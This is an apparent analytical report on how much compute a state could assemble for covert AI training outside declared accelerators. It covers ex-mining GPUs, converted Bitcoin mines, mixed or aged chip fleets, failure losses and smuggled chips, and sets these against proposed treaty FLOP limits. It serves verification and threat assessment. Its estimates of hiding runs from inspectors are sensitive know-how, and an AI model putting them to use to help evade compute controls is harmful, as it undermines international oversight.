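Bitcoin ASICs can't handle even small changes to mining. *APoW* (2026) proposes a modified proof of work that would let mining pools check whether their members are honest. According to the paper, most existing ASICs probably couldn't run it, although nobody has tried it on real chips. The cleanest way to support it would be a new circuit that compares the first bits of each hash with an adjustable pattern instead of zeros.

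Bitcoin-mining ASICs count as zero H100-equivalents because hashing involves no floating-point arithmetic, although their hash rates can look like supercomputer scores. According to its *Form 10-K*, the American mining company Core Scientific was running about 151,400 Bitcoin machines at the end of 2025, at a combined 17.9 × 10^18 hashes per second. That number is larger than LineShine's 16-bit peak, which counts floating-point operations per second.

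### How many graphics cards mined Ethereum

Ethereum's developers wanted to keep ASICs out of mining, so they chose a hash function that repeatedly reads random parts of a dataset of several gigabytes. Memory speed limits this work, and ordinary graphics cards do it well. Mining ended on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum switched to proof of stake, which gives the right to add blocks to people who deposit currency rather than those who do the most computing.

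Nobody counted the cards, but dividing the network's hash rate by the rate of a typical card gives an estimate. Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues (2023), in *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge*, give a network rate of 873.93 trillion hashes per second a week before the switch. For the typical card, McDonald (2021), in *Ethereum Emissions*, collected thousands of benchmarks from miners and found a median power draw of 109 watts. He estimates that popular hardware reached 0.48 million hashes per second per watt by the time of the switch. Statistics from mining software in late 2021 gave only 0.34 million, because many miners still used older cards. With 0.4 million as a middle value, the calculation is

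109 W × 0.4 million hashes/s per watt ≈ 44 million hashes/s per card

(8.74 × 10^14 hashes/s) ÷ (4.4 × 10^7 hashes/s per card) ≈ 20 million cards

The two efficiency figures from McDonald give a range of 17 to 24 million cards. The true number is probably a little lower, since a few companies sold ASICs for Ethereum. Twenty million is about seven months of worldwide desktop card shipments at the 2024 rate, which is believable because miners built up their stock over several years.

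Many of these cards were weak even when new. In the software statistics that McDonald cites, the RTX 3070 made up 17% of the Nvidia cards, and the RX 580, from 2017, made up a third of the AMD cards. The RTX 3070 has a 16-bit peak of about 41 trillion FLOP/s. The RX 580 has no matrix units and reaches about 6 trillion. If a third of all the cards matched the RTX 3070 and the rest matched the RX 580, the average would be about 18 trillion FLOP/s, and 20 million cards would equal roughly 360,000 H100s.

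### Why mining rigs train badly

Most mining cards have 4 to 12 gigabytes of memory. Those with 4 gigabytes became unable to mine Ethereum about two years before its switch to proof of stake, when its dataset outgrew their memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a model with 7 billion parameters would fill 14 cards of 8 gigabytes each, before counting intermediate results.

The computers around the cards are an even bigger problem. A mining card only receives a header and occasionally sends back a nonce, so builders usually connect it to the motherboard through one lane of the expansion bus instead of the normal 16. One lane of the version common at the time carries about 1 gigabyte per second in each direction. The host needs only a cheap processor and a few gigabytes of main memory, which is too little for software like RoundPipe. McDonald found that most of Ethereum's hash rate came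 from machines with around six cards, and that everything except the cards in a purpose-built rig could draw as little as 20 watts, compared with 350 watts for a single large server CPU.

Suppose a state has 300 rigs with six RTX 3070s each, equivalent to about 75 H100s. Three rigs can hold one copy of the 7-billion-parameter model, so there are 100 copies. With 4 million tokens per batch, the arithmetic for one update takes about 6 seconds at 40% utilisation. Each rig must also send about 9 gigabytes to average its gradients with the other copies. This takes 75 seconds over ordinary 1-gigabit Ethernet, so the cards are busy only 7% of the time. In 90 days the rigs would perform about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which exceeds the stricter proposed treaty limit of 10^22 FLOP but is only about a sixtieth of the looser limit of 10^24. Exchanging gradients less often could raise the total severalfold,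 though the model would learn somewhat less from the same amount of computation.

A state could instead move the cards from the rigs into proper servers. Eight RTX 3070s would provide a third of an H100-equivalent and 64 gigabytes of memory. Two new RTX 5090s have the same amount of memory, can do more arithmetic, and cost about $4,000 at list price. Rebuilding old rigs makes sense only for a state that can't buy newer cards.

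### How many cards are left

Many miners first tried other currencies. Kiffer and colleagues converted the hash rates of 20 smaller networks into equivalent Ethereum hash rates and found that at least 41% of Ethereum's mining power had moved to them at the peak. On 1 March 2023 at least 12% was still there, even though mining earned about an eighth of what it had before. If those miners used typical cards, that 12% amounts to 2.4 million cards worldwide, equivalent to about 43,000 H100s. The number has probably fallen since, but there is no later count of this kind.

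Other owners sold their cards or rented them out through online marketplaces. Two large mining companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, moved theirs to AI and other heavy computing, although Kiffer and colleagues note that both reported major losses.

Far more cards may still work than remain in rigs. If a third of the 20 million date from 2021 and the rest from 2018 on average, about 3 million would still work today if cards last five years on average, and about 15 million if they last nine. Miners often ran their cards below full power (at about 74% of rated power in McDonald's data), which may make the longer lifespan more likely. But most surviving cards are probably now in home computers, and any estimate of the total stock of gaming cards already includes many of them.

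Even a small remaining stock of mining GPUs could matter to a treaty. About 8,000 RTX 3070s could reach the looser limit of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, but they would need about 1,000 proper servers and a fast network to get near that utilisation.

### What a mine lacks as a data centre

A mine and an AI data centre can have the same grid connection but otherwise have little in common. The simplest mines are sheds or containers in which fans blow outside air through the machines. McDonald uses an overhead of about 10% for cooling and other site equipment, based on what Bitcoin miners told researchers at Cambridge. AI data centres have much less of their supply left for computing. Core Scientific's ten sites had 1.4 gigawatts of utility power at the end of 2025, but the company could lease only about 920 megawatts to customers. Cooling, electrical losses and reserve capacity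 presumably account for the rest.

AI hardware is harder to cool because its heat is so concentrated. Core Scientific puts traditional data centres at 5 to 15 kilowatts per rack and AI data centres at 50 or more, with new installations increasingly above 100. Air cooling is often not enough at that density, so new buildings tend to pipe liquid to the chips.

A mine also needs very little networking, because block headers and nonces are tiny and each machine works independently. A training cluster may need 400 gigabits per second for every chip, along with switches and optical cables that can carry that traffic.

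A power cut costs a miner only the income from the lost hours, so many mines accept cheaper electricity contracts that let the supplier cut their power. Interruptions do more harm to a training run, so commercial AI sites have backup generators. A state that wanted only one model could do without the generators and accept the interruptions.

### What conversions have involved

Core Scientific has the longest public record. It signed its first AI contract, for 16 megawatts in Austin, in February 2024. By early 2025 its customer CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, had leased about 590 megawatts. CoreWeave then tried to buy the company, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the deal. Fortune (2025) said AI firms were turning to miners because they needed large amounts of power.

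Core Scientific could not simply swap the machines. It committed to demolishing mining facilities, and its *Form 10-Q/A* corrects its accounts because it had kept listing those facilities at full value afterwards. The error had reached $124.7 million by September 2025.

TeraWulf is fitting out AI buildings at its Lake Mariner site in New York State, and they should total 438 megawatts. Two buildings and half of another were operating in February 2026, and the two largest, at 168 megawatts each, were due in the second half of the year.

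IREN, an Australian company with sites in Canada and Texas, is replacing its mining hardware with GPUs. In a call transcript published by Equibles, its management said it was removing Bitcoin ASICs from two sites in British Columbia to install GPUs, after similar work at a third. These halls use air-cooled versions of Nvidia's B200 and B300. IREN (2026) announced in March that it had agreed to buy more than 50,000 B300s, with delivery in phases through the second half of the year. Installation at these sites can apparently follow a purchase within months. The replacement was still expensive for the mining business, and IREN reported a net loss of $684 million for the quarter to June 2026, which it attributed partly to write-downs.

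| Company and site | AI capacity | Progress | Work on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific, several US sites | 590 MW for CoreWeave | 243 MW billed in early 2026 and 485 MW by the third quarter; the rest due by early 2027 | Demolition and rebuilding |
| TeraWulf, Lake Mariner | 438 MW planned | Buildings due in stages up to late 2026 | Dedicated AI buildings |
| IREN, British Columbia | Not given by site | One site fitted out, two in preparation | New GPUs in former mining halls |

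NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026) gives the 485-megawatt figure, which Core Scientific reached a little over two years after the first large contract. The company says a conventional large data centre takes 18 to 24 months or longer to build, not counting the wait for a grid connection, and that transformers, switchgear and generators alone can take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Its conversions were therefore no faster than building from scratch, but using old mines avoided the wait for a grid connection. Chowdhary's *Core Scientific Exits Bitcoin Mining by End of 2026* (2026) reports that the company will finish leaving mining this quarter.

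The land and power at a mine are a small part of the cost of an AI data centre. Core Scientific recently paid about $233 million for land and power in Texas that should support 430 megawatts, or about $0.5 million per megawatt. The Block's *TeraWulf posts higher revenue, wider loss in 2025* reports $6.5 billion of financing for AI sites, against 522 megawatts of leased capacity. That is about $12 million per megawatt, though financing is only a rough guide to construction cost. Filling a megawatt with H100s would cost another $18 million, assuming each costs $25,000 and uses 1.37 kilowatts, including its share of the site's overhead.

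### Places for chips from elsewhere

A 100-megawatt Bitcoin mine gives a state no extra training capacity while it is full of ASICs. If the state replaced them with 73,000 H100s, the same power supply would support a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 40 days at 40% utilisation. Older chips would suit a basic mine better because they are easier to cool with air. The 100,000 A100s discussed in the section on older accelerators would need about 80 megawatts.

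A Bitcoin mine converted to AI training would need to get all its accelerators from elsewhere, so mines would add nothing to what a country could train if inspectors could account for all of its AI chips. If the country had chips that inspectors could not account for, using a mine would spare it the wait for a large grid connection, which can take years, and the mine's electricity use might look much the same after the conversion.

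## What is lost when hardware is mixed or outdated

The estimates so far mostly assume that a state has one type of chip. A state that gathered hidden hardware would probably end up with several types, many of them old, and adding up their peak rates would overstate its usable computing power. In tests, good software has kept about 80% to 100% of the combined speed that the different chips reached separately. With poor software, slow chips can hold fast ones back so much that the state would do better to leave the slow ones out. Failures are a bigger problem for old hardware, and in a run on 50,000 chips they could easily take up a fifth to half of the time.

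### Waiting for the slowest chip

In ordinary (synchronous) training, every chip must finish its share of the batch before the software can average the gradients and update the parameters. Each step therefore takes as long as the slowest chip needs.

Suppose a state has 10,000 fast chips and 10,000 slow ones, and a fast chip is four times as fast as a slow one. An A100 and an RTX 3090 gaming card differ by roughly this much. If a slow chip has a speed of 1, the combined peak is

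10,000 × 4 + 10,000 × 1 = 50,000

If every chip gets the same amount of work, the fast chips finish in a quarter of the time and then wait for the slow ones. All 20,000 chips then run at an effective speed of 1, for a total of 20,000, or 40% of the peak. The fast chips alone would reach 40,000, so adding the slow ones halves the speed of training. With equal shares, slow chips help only if they outnumber the fast ones by more than three to one.

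If each chip's share of the work matches its speed, all the chips finish together and the total is 50,000, which is 25% more than the fast chips could do alone. A real split is never quite this exact. If the slow chips turn out to be 10% slower than planned, every step takes 11% longer on all 20,000 chips.

Even identical chips lose time this way. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, studied 3,079 training jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, each on GPUs of a single type. Waiting for slow workers wasted 10.4% of all GPU hours. Faulty machines were the main cause in only 1.7% of the slow jobs. More often the work was uneven, for example because the last part of the model needs extra computation. In one job the team adjusted by hand how the layers were split and sped up training by 9.9%, but the forward pass in the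 last group of layers still took 1.55 times as long as in the others.

### Ways to divide the work

The simplest remedy is to give faster chips more text. If an A100 is 2.5 times as fast as a V100, it can process five texts while the V100 processes two. The software must then weight each chip's gradients by the number of texts it processed, or the texts on slow chips would count too much. This works when each chip, or each small group of identical chips, can hold the whole model.

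For larger models, the software can give faster chips more layers. For example, a pipeline of 16 A100s and 16 RTX 3090s could split the 80 layers of the 70-billion-parameter model from the section on gaming GPUs by giving each A100 four layers and each RTX 3090 one. Every chip would then need about the same time per text. The layers would take up 56 gigabytes on each A100 and 14 on each RTX 3090, which fits if the A100s have 80 gigabytes of memory.

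It also helps to group identical chips that share a fast network. Chips within a group average gradients or split layers, and the software sends only the pipeline's intermediate results between groups. When the chips come from different makers, this avoids combining gradients across communication software that was not designed to work together.

Asynchronous training removes the waiting by letting each chip send its gradient when it is ready and carry on. But by the time a slow chip finishes, the fast ones have changed the parameters several times, so its gradient is based on an outdated version of the model. Lin and colleagues say that developers rarely use such methods because they worry about accuracy. There is little evidence on how much quality a large model would lose. The closest comparison is low-communication training, which Epoch AI estimates loses about a third of the compute with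 eight replicas.

### Measured results

An early system, *HetPipe* (2020), combined several weak GPUs of different types into one pipeline and ran several such pipelines in parallel. It let the pipelines fall out of sync by a limited amount. The paper proves that training still converges, but not that the model would be as good for the same amount of computation.

Later systems search automatically for a good division of work. Metis, from 2024, can give each pipeline stage its own mix of methods, but *HexiScale* (2024) points out that Metis's search favours one method over others that are often faster. *HARP* (2025) adds that Metis needs the same number of GPUs in every server, which would have left half of the 12 GPUs in one of HARP's tests unused. *HARP* also reports that HexiScale was 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast as Metis in earlier tests.

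*Zorse* (Guo, Daudjee and colleagues, 2025) tested three mixed clusters of up to 128 Nvidia GPUs, including two cheaper data-centre types, the A10G and the T4. Each GPU type achieved about the same utilisation in the mix as on its own. The utilisation figures in the table below look high partly because the measure normally includes work that the software repeats to save memory. Without that work, 63% would fall to about 47%, 34% to about 25% and 15% to about 12%.

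The largest published tests come from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In *H2*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-billion-parameter model on four types of accelerator from unnamed makers. They measured each type in its own cluster of 256 chips, then compared the mixed cluster with the sum of those results. The type with the highest peak rate came third when tested alone because it has only 32 gigabytes of memory and had to keep moving data to and from the host computer.

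With all four types together, the 1,024 chips reached 104% of the separate clusters' combined throughput. A mix can beat the sum because the early stages of a pipeline need the most memory. The team gave those stages to the chips with the most memory, so the others could drop slow memory-saving methods. However, the 104% result used a batch four times as large as in each separate cluster. With the original batch size, the mix reached only 77%. The separate clusters were also fairly inefficient, so even at 104%, the mixed cluster sustained only about 19–34% of its combined peak, judging by the paper's rough peak rates.

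Two small-scale studies mixed Nvidia chips with those of other makers. *HetCCL* (2026) replaced one of two A800 servers with another maker's server, and each training step took 7.6% longer. Going from two mixed servers to four raised the speed about 1.7-fold. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) reached nearly the speed of Nvidia GPUs alone, but the two makes were almost equally fast, so the result is weak evidence about chips of very unequal speed.

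| Test | Hardware | Parameters | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 4 H100s, 16 A100s | 65 billion | 63% of combined peak |
| Guo and colleagues | 8 A100s, 16 A10Gs, 16 V100s, 24 T4s | 33 billion | 34% of combined peak |
| Guo and colleagues | 16 A10Gs, 16 V100s, 96 T4s in two regions | 33 billion | 15% of combined peak |
| Tang and colleagues | 768 chips of three types | 100 billion | 90–109% of the separate clusters' total |
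| Tang and colleagues | 1,024 chips of four types | 100 billion | 77–104% of the separate clusters' total |
| *HetCCL* | One A800 server, one from another maker | 8 billion | 93% of two A800 servers |
| *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* | AMD and Nvidia GPUs | 7–8 billion | 94–98% of Nvidia alone |

None of these tests used anywhere near the tens of thousands of chips that a large covert run would need, but the software problem seems manageable. Tang and colleagues' program found a plan for 1,408 chips of two types in 12 seconds, while they report that Metis needs 10 minutes for 64 chips.

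Chips sold under one name can also differ in speed. *Poseidon* (2026) lists three versions of Huawei's Atlas A2 accelerators, with peaks of 280, 313 and 376 trillion FLOP/s. A state that had equal numbers of each and split the work evenly among them would lose 13% of their combined peak.

### Memory, number formats and links

Memory often limits how well the software can balance the work. The H100s in Guo and colleagues' test were almost three times as fast as the A100s but had only slightly more memory, so they could not hold three times as many layers. On that cluster, HexiScale reached 25% of peak with the 65-billion-parameter model, while Zorse reached 63%. Zorse moves layers it is not using to the host computer's memory. In a separate test on identical GPUs, the strongest version of this method reduced GPU memory use by 40% but also reduced speed by 20%.

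Chips from different makers can also give slightly different answers. They may add up long sums in a different order, which changes the rounding. Tang and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each of their four chips and compared the loss with the loss on an A100. The average difference was between 0.4% and 1.2%. This result is encouraging, but 300 steps are too few to rule out problems that build up over months.

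A mixed run may also have to use a number format that every chip supports. If a state adds A100s to a cluster of H100s, the simplest choice is 16-bit arithmetic throughout, which gives up the H100's doubled rate in FP8. Adding V100s would mean using FP16 with loss scaling, at least on those chips.

Slow links matter less when they carry only pipeline traffic. In the example with A100s and RTX 3090s, one copy of the model processes a text of 4,096 tokens in about 0.7 seconds at 40% utilisation. For each text, it sends 67 megabytes each way between the two groups, which requires about 0.8 gigabits per second in each direction. A fleet of 10,000 chips of each type would hold 625 copies and need about 480 gigabits per second each way. That is a lot of bandwidth between distant sites but easy to provide within a building.

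Tang and colleagues found that their run took 10% longer when data passed through the host computers over an ordinary network protocol instead of going directly from chip to chip. The loss is greater when long distances are combined with small memories. On Guo and colleagues' two-region cluster, utilisation fell from 39% with a 7-billion-parameter model to 15% with a 33-billion-parameter one.

### Failures among 50,000 chips

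In synchronous training, one broken chip normally stops the whole run. If each chip fails with a small probability p in any given hour, the chance that none of 50,000 fails is

(1 − p)^50,000 ≈ e^(−50,000p)

*Checkmate* (2025) gives a rate of 2 × 10^-5 failures per GPU-hour for Meta's training of Llama 3 on H100s. At that rate, 50,000 chips would average one failure an hour and have a 37% (e^-1) chance of running for an hour without one.

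*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) reports 2.34 and 6.50 failures per thousand server-days on two A100 clusters at Meta, with peaks near 17.5. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) cites a daily failure rate of 1.5% per server at Alibaba, or about 15 per thousand server-days, which is close to that peak. Servers with older chips might well fail more often than these.

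The best long-term record comes from the Titan supercomputer, whose GPUs averaged 2.9 years between failures. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020) describes three rounds of repairs to the GPU hardware and finds that reliability depended strongly on cooling. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) reports that Titan's older batch of GPUs had many more failures than the newer one. Defects in one product probably caused some of Titan's failures, so the record is an imperfect guide to ageing. But a state that put old chips in a badly cooled building should still expect more failures than a good data centre has.

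To limit the damage, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the optimiser's data. Frequent saving takes time, while infrequent saving means repeating more work after a failure. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARe*, give this formula for the useful share of time:

useful share = F × (1 − S/C) ÷ (F + C/2 + R)

F is the average time between failures, S the time to save a checkpoint, C the interval between checkpoints and R the time to restart. Each failure costs the restart plus, on average, half an interval of repeated work. The best interval is

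C = S + √(S² + 2S(F + R))

At the failure rate of Meta's less reliable A100 cluster, a 50,000-chip cluster would have a failure every 35 minutes. If a save takes 5 minutes and a restart takes 10, the best interval between saves is 27 minutes, and only 49% of the time is useful. The table also assumes a 10-minute restart, with eight chips per server.

| Failure rate taken from | Failures per hour | Chance of an hour without failure | Useful time, 5-minute saves | Useful time, 10-second saves |
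|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's more reliable A100 cluster | 0.6 | 54% | 67% | 86% |
| Llama 3 training on H100s | 1.0 | 37% | 59% | 80% |
| Meta's less reliable A100 cluster | 1.7 | 18% | 49% | 72% |
| Titan | 2.0 | 14% | 46% | 69% |
| Alibaba | 3.9 | 2% | 33% | 54% |

Kokolis and colleagues consider 5 minutes typical for saving a checkpoint and 10 seconds achievable if training continues during the save. A checkpoint of the 300-billion-parameter model takes about 4.2 terabytes, so saving it in 5 minutes requires storage that can write 14 gigabytes per second. Saving it in 10 seconds would require 420 gigabytes per second, unless the chips keep copies in other servers' memory.

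Better software can also reduce the time lost to restarts. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) calculates that Meta would have a failure every 18 minutes when training on 100,000 GPUs. If each restart took 10 minutes, only 44% of the time would be useful. The paper's system restarts only the copy of the model that was using the broken chip, while the other copies keep training. This shortened the interruption to 3 minutes and raised useful time to 80%. The team found no meaningful loss of accuracy, but tested this on only 256 GPUs.

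An operator can also remove the worst machines. Kokolis and colleagues identified 24 servers, 1.2% of one cluster, that kept failing because of ageing, defects or wrong settings. Replacing such servers across the two clusters cut the failure rate of large jobs from 14% to 4%. Chips that produce wrong results without stopping are harder to find. In a run on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven servers, and some investigations took days.

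### Generating samples and updating weights

After the main training run, developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning and its work as an agent. The model generates samples, such as attempts at a mathematics problem or programming task. A checker scores them, and the software then adjusts the model's parameters (weights) to make high-scoring samples more likely.

Updating the weights and generating samples need very different hardware. Updating the weights is ordinary training, while generating samples depends more on memory speed. Each group of generating chips can work alone, except to send back text and receive new weights from time to time. Ten million tokens of samples take up about 40 megabytes, at 4 bytes per token. New 16-bit weights for a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes and arrive in about two minutes over a 10-gigabit link. The generating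 chips can keep using slightly outdated weights while they wait.

Weaker chips are better suited to generating samples than to the main training run. Five RTX 5090s have just enough memory to run the 70-billion-parameter model for generation, while training it takes 35. Gaming cards, like old V100s, also have high memory bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed. A group of RTX 5090s that matches an H100's arithmetic speed has 2.5 times its memory bandwidth. If a server fails, the run loses only the samples that server was generating.

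*AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared two Nvidia chips for the Chinese market. The H800 has the H100's arithmetic speed, while the H20 has far less arithmetic speed but fast memory. Per dollar of rent, the H20 was 2.72 times as good as the H800 at generating samples, and the H800 was 3.12 times as good as the H20 at updating weights. A mixture of the two trained up to 1.5 times as fast as either type alone on the same budget. Five H20s could not match one H800 at updating weights, although the team counts them as equal in theory.

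The H20's memory is faster than an H100's, so it is not really a weak chip for this purpose. The result is better evidence for chips with fast memory than for old hardware in general. *HetRL* (2025) tested a more varied mix. Adding other types of GPU to 24 A100s made reinforcement learning 1.57 to 2 times as fast, with comparable accuracy after the same number of steps.

How much a state could gain by moving generation to weaker chips depends on how much of the work is generation. When separate chips handle generation and updates, the slower job limits the speed of the run. In tests on eight GPUs, *AREAL-DTA* (2026) found that the best split with an existing system was two for generation and six for updates. With its own faster update method, the best split was five for generation and three for updates. If weaker chips took over all the generation and could keep up, all eight GPUs could work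 on updates, and the run would be 1.3 times as fast in the first case and 2.7 times as fast in the second.

Agents that use software tools can spend even longer generating samples, because they often have to wait for the tools. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) found that training such agents was about twice as fast when sample generation and model updates ran at the same time on separate GPUs as when they took turns on the same ones.

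### Multipliers for estimates

The multipliers below apply to the utilisation each type of chip reaches alone in a short test. They assume a mixed fleet of 50,000 older accelerators training one model. If utilisation in the short test is 40%, the fleet would reach about 32% at a well-run site and 11% at a poorly run one. The 21% from the Apertus run, which earlier sections used as a cautious figure, lies between the two.

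| Loss | Well-run site | Poorly run site | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal speed | 1.0 | 0.8 | Measured on 1,024 and 1,408 chips; a fourfold difference with equal shares would give 0.4 |
| Unequal memory | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 assumed, 0.8 measured on small clusters |
| Different number formats | 1.0 | 0.95 | Assumed |
| Slow links between groups | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 assumed, 0.9 measured on 1,408 chips |
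| Failures and checkpoints | 0.8 | 0.5 | Calculated from measured failure rates and assumed restart times |
| All of the above | 0.8 | 0.27 | Product |
| Asynchronous updates, if used | 0.9 | 0.7 | Assumed |

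## How much compute exists outside frontier accelerators

A great deal of computing hardware exists besides frontier accelerators, but most of it is scattered across homes, offices and cloud servers, where no state could use it for a single training run. A large state that secretly gathered 5% of the world's surviving A100s could perform about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP with them in 90 days. A middle power using half of a national supercomputer could perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Both are small compared with what the known stocks of AI chips can do, but exceed the proposed treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP.

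### Counting the world's computers

Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, estimated that general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007, and that this capacity was growing by 58% a year. Their inventory covered 60 categories of technology from 1986 to 2007 (Hilbert and López, *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity*). For computation, they counted the maximum installed capacity, as if every machine ran at full speed all the time. Most of this capacity was in personal computers and game consoles, and only a few per cent was in servers and supercomputers.

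This total counts instructions rather than FLOP, so it can't be used directly in a training estimate. One instruction might move a number, compare two numbers or, on an Intel CPU with AMX, perform 16,384 FLOP. If the growth rate had held until the end of 2015, the total would have reached about 2.5 × 10^20 instructions per second. That is within the range of 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s that the research group AI Impacts estimated for the same date. Extending the trend to 2026 would give about 4 × 10^22 instructions per second, but AI chips have changed computing too much since 2015 for that number to mean much.

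Current estimates mostly cover AI chips. Epoch AI based its January 2026 total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents on sales of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts their power requirement at over 10 gigawatts. Later Epoch AI figures imply about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

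The total must be much larger by now. *Compute Forecast*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, projected growth of 2.25-fold a year from about 10 million in March 2025, which gives about 41 million for December 2026. Epoch AI's figure of 20 million would reach 50 million if the stock grew as fast as sales, at about 2.5-fold a year. The comparisons below use 45 million as the current total.

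The earlier sections measure H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed, but Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* sets one H100-equivalent at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice the H100's 16-bit rate. Most recent chips also run twice as fast in 8 bits, so they count the same in both units. A chip with no faster 8-bit mode counts half as much in Epoch AI's unit, so a V100 is worth about 0.06 H100-equivalents instead of 0.13. Neither unit accounts for memory or software, though Epoch AI considers its conversion most accurate for training.

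### Who owns the AI chips

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of this computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. It counts rented chips as the cloud company's, so it attributes to OpenAI and Anthropic very little of the computing power they use. It also doesn't record the country where a chip is installed, and it counts a chip when the maker books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches it on.

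Locating chips is harder than counting how many were sold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the survey of 500 systems discussed in the section on scientific machines, relied on public information about individual sites. Pilz and colleagues estimated that it covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing power.

China's share is especially uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's, so China's total would be around 1.9 million H100-equivalents.

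The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up alleged cases of diversion, which involve about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Allegations against employees of the server maker Supermicro and against the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed account for almost 90% of that. Epoch AI then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected. This gives a median of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handles, and gives 700,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI had to estimate from evidence on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

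ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher total for China of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This total includes computing that Chinese customers rent from data centres abroad. Epoch AI's lower figure is better for assessing covert training, since a government could hardly hide a prohibited run in someone else's data centre.

LineShine's 11,000 H100-equivalents make up about 0.6% of China's computing power by Epoch AI's figures and 0.4% by ChinaTalk's. The smuggled chips have 60 times LineShine's computing power, and many of them are B200s, which are newer than the H100. At 40% utilisation, the smuggled chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in four to five days.

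### Totals by type of hardware

The table collects the world stocks estimated in earlier sections. Power is the rated power of the chips, except for supercomputers, where it is the power drawn by the whole machine.

| Hardware | Units | H100-equivalents: low | Central | High | Likely utilisation | Power, MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server CPUs with matrix units | 30 million | 2.1 million | 4.3 million | 5.7 million | 3–14% | 10,500 |
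| Three CPU-only supercomputers | 300,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 | 15–25% | 42 for LineShine |
| Six accelerator supercomputers | 227,000 | 139,000 | 139,000 | 163,000 | 21–40% | 116 without CNIS |
| V100s and A100s | 1.1 million | 86,000 | 320,000 | 640,000 | 11–32% | 420 |
| Top gaming cards (RTX 4090) | 1.5 million | 170,000 | 250,000 | 330,000 | 2–32% | 675 |
| Large FPGAs | 740,000 | 27,000 | 50,000 | 75,000 | 15%, untested | 140 |
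| Graphics cards still mining | Under 2.4 million | – | – | 43,000 | 3% | Under 260 |

The central figures add up to about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of Epoch AI's total for AI chips at the end of 2025. Server CPUs make up 85% of the 5 million, and they sustain a far smaller share of their peak performance than accelerators do. The table leaves out CPUs without matrix units, which would add at most 1.3 million H100-equivalents. It also leaves out ordinary gaming cards, which would add up to 5 million but mostly have too little memory. Some chips, including the A100s sold since 2022, are counted in both the table and Epoch AI's total.

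The range for CPUs depends mainly on how many have matrix units, from 15 to 40 million. For V100s and A100s it depends on how long they last, and for FPGAs on how many are as fast as AMD's strongest chip. Utilisation depends mainly on the network for CPUs and on the size of the fleet for gaming cards.

### A large state

Suppose a country has a tenth of the world's 980,000 surviving A100s and A800s, and its government diverts half of them to a secret site. That gives it 49,000 chips. At 21% utilisation, the figure from the Apertus run, they would perform

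49,000 × (3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s) × 0.21 × (7.78 × 10^6 s) ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP

in 90 days and about 10^26 in a year. The fleet would pass 10^24 FLOP in under four days and 10^25 in 36. Its batches would need to be several times larger than the 16 million tokens in earlier examples.

These chips can run together because they are nearly identical, share a number format and fit in one building. Assuming the same 5% share, the state has about 5,000 surviving V100s, but they would add only 4% to the peak and would need FP16, so leaving them out makes little difference. Gaming cards would lengthen the pipeline and are more useful for generating samples later.

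The next table changes one assumption at a time. The lifetimes come from Epoch AI, and the utilisation range comes from the multipliers for mixed and failing hardware.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High | 90-day total, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's A100s diverted | 1% | 5% | 10% | 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Average life of an A100 | 3 years | 5 years | 9 years | 7 × 10^24 to 4.3 × 10^25 |
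| Utilisation | 11% | 21% | 32% | 1.3 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^25 |
| All three | – | – | – | 7 × 10^23 to 1.3 × 10^26 |

The share of compute that the government diverts matters most, and there is no good evidence of how large it would be. It depends on who owns the chips, how many owners would cooperate and how many would reveal the diversion. The extreme totals in the last row are unlikely because all three assumptions would have to push the total in the same direction.

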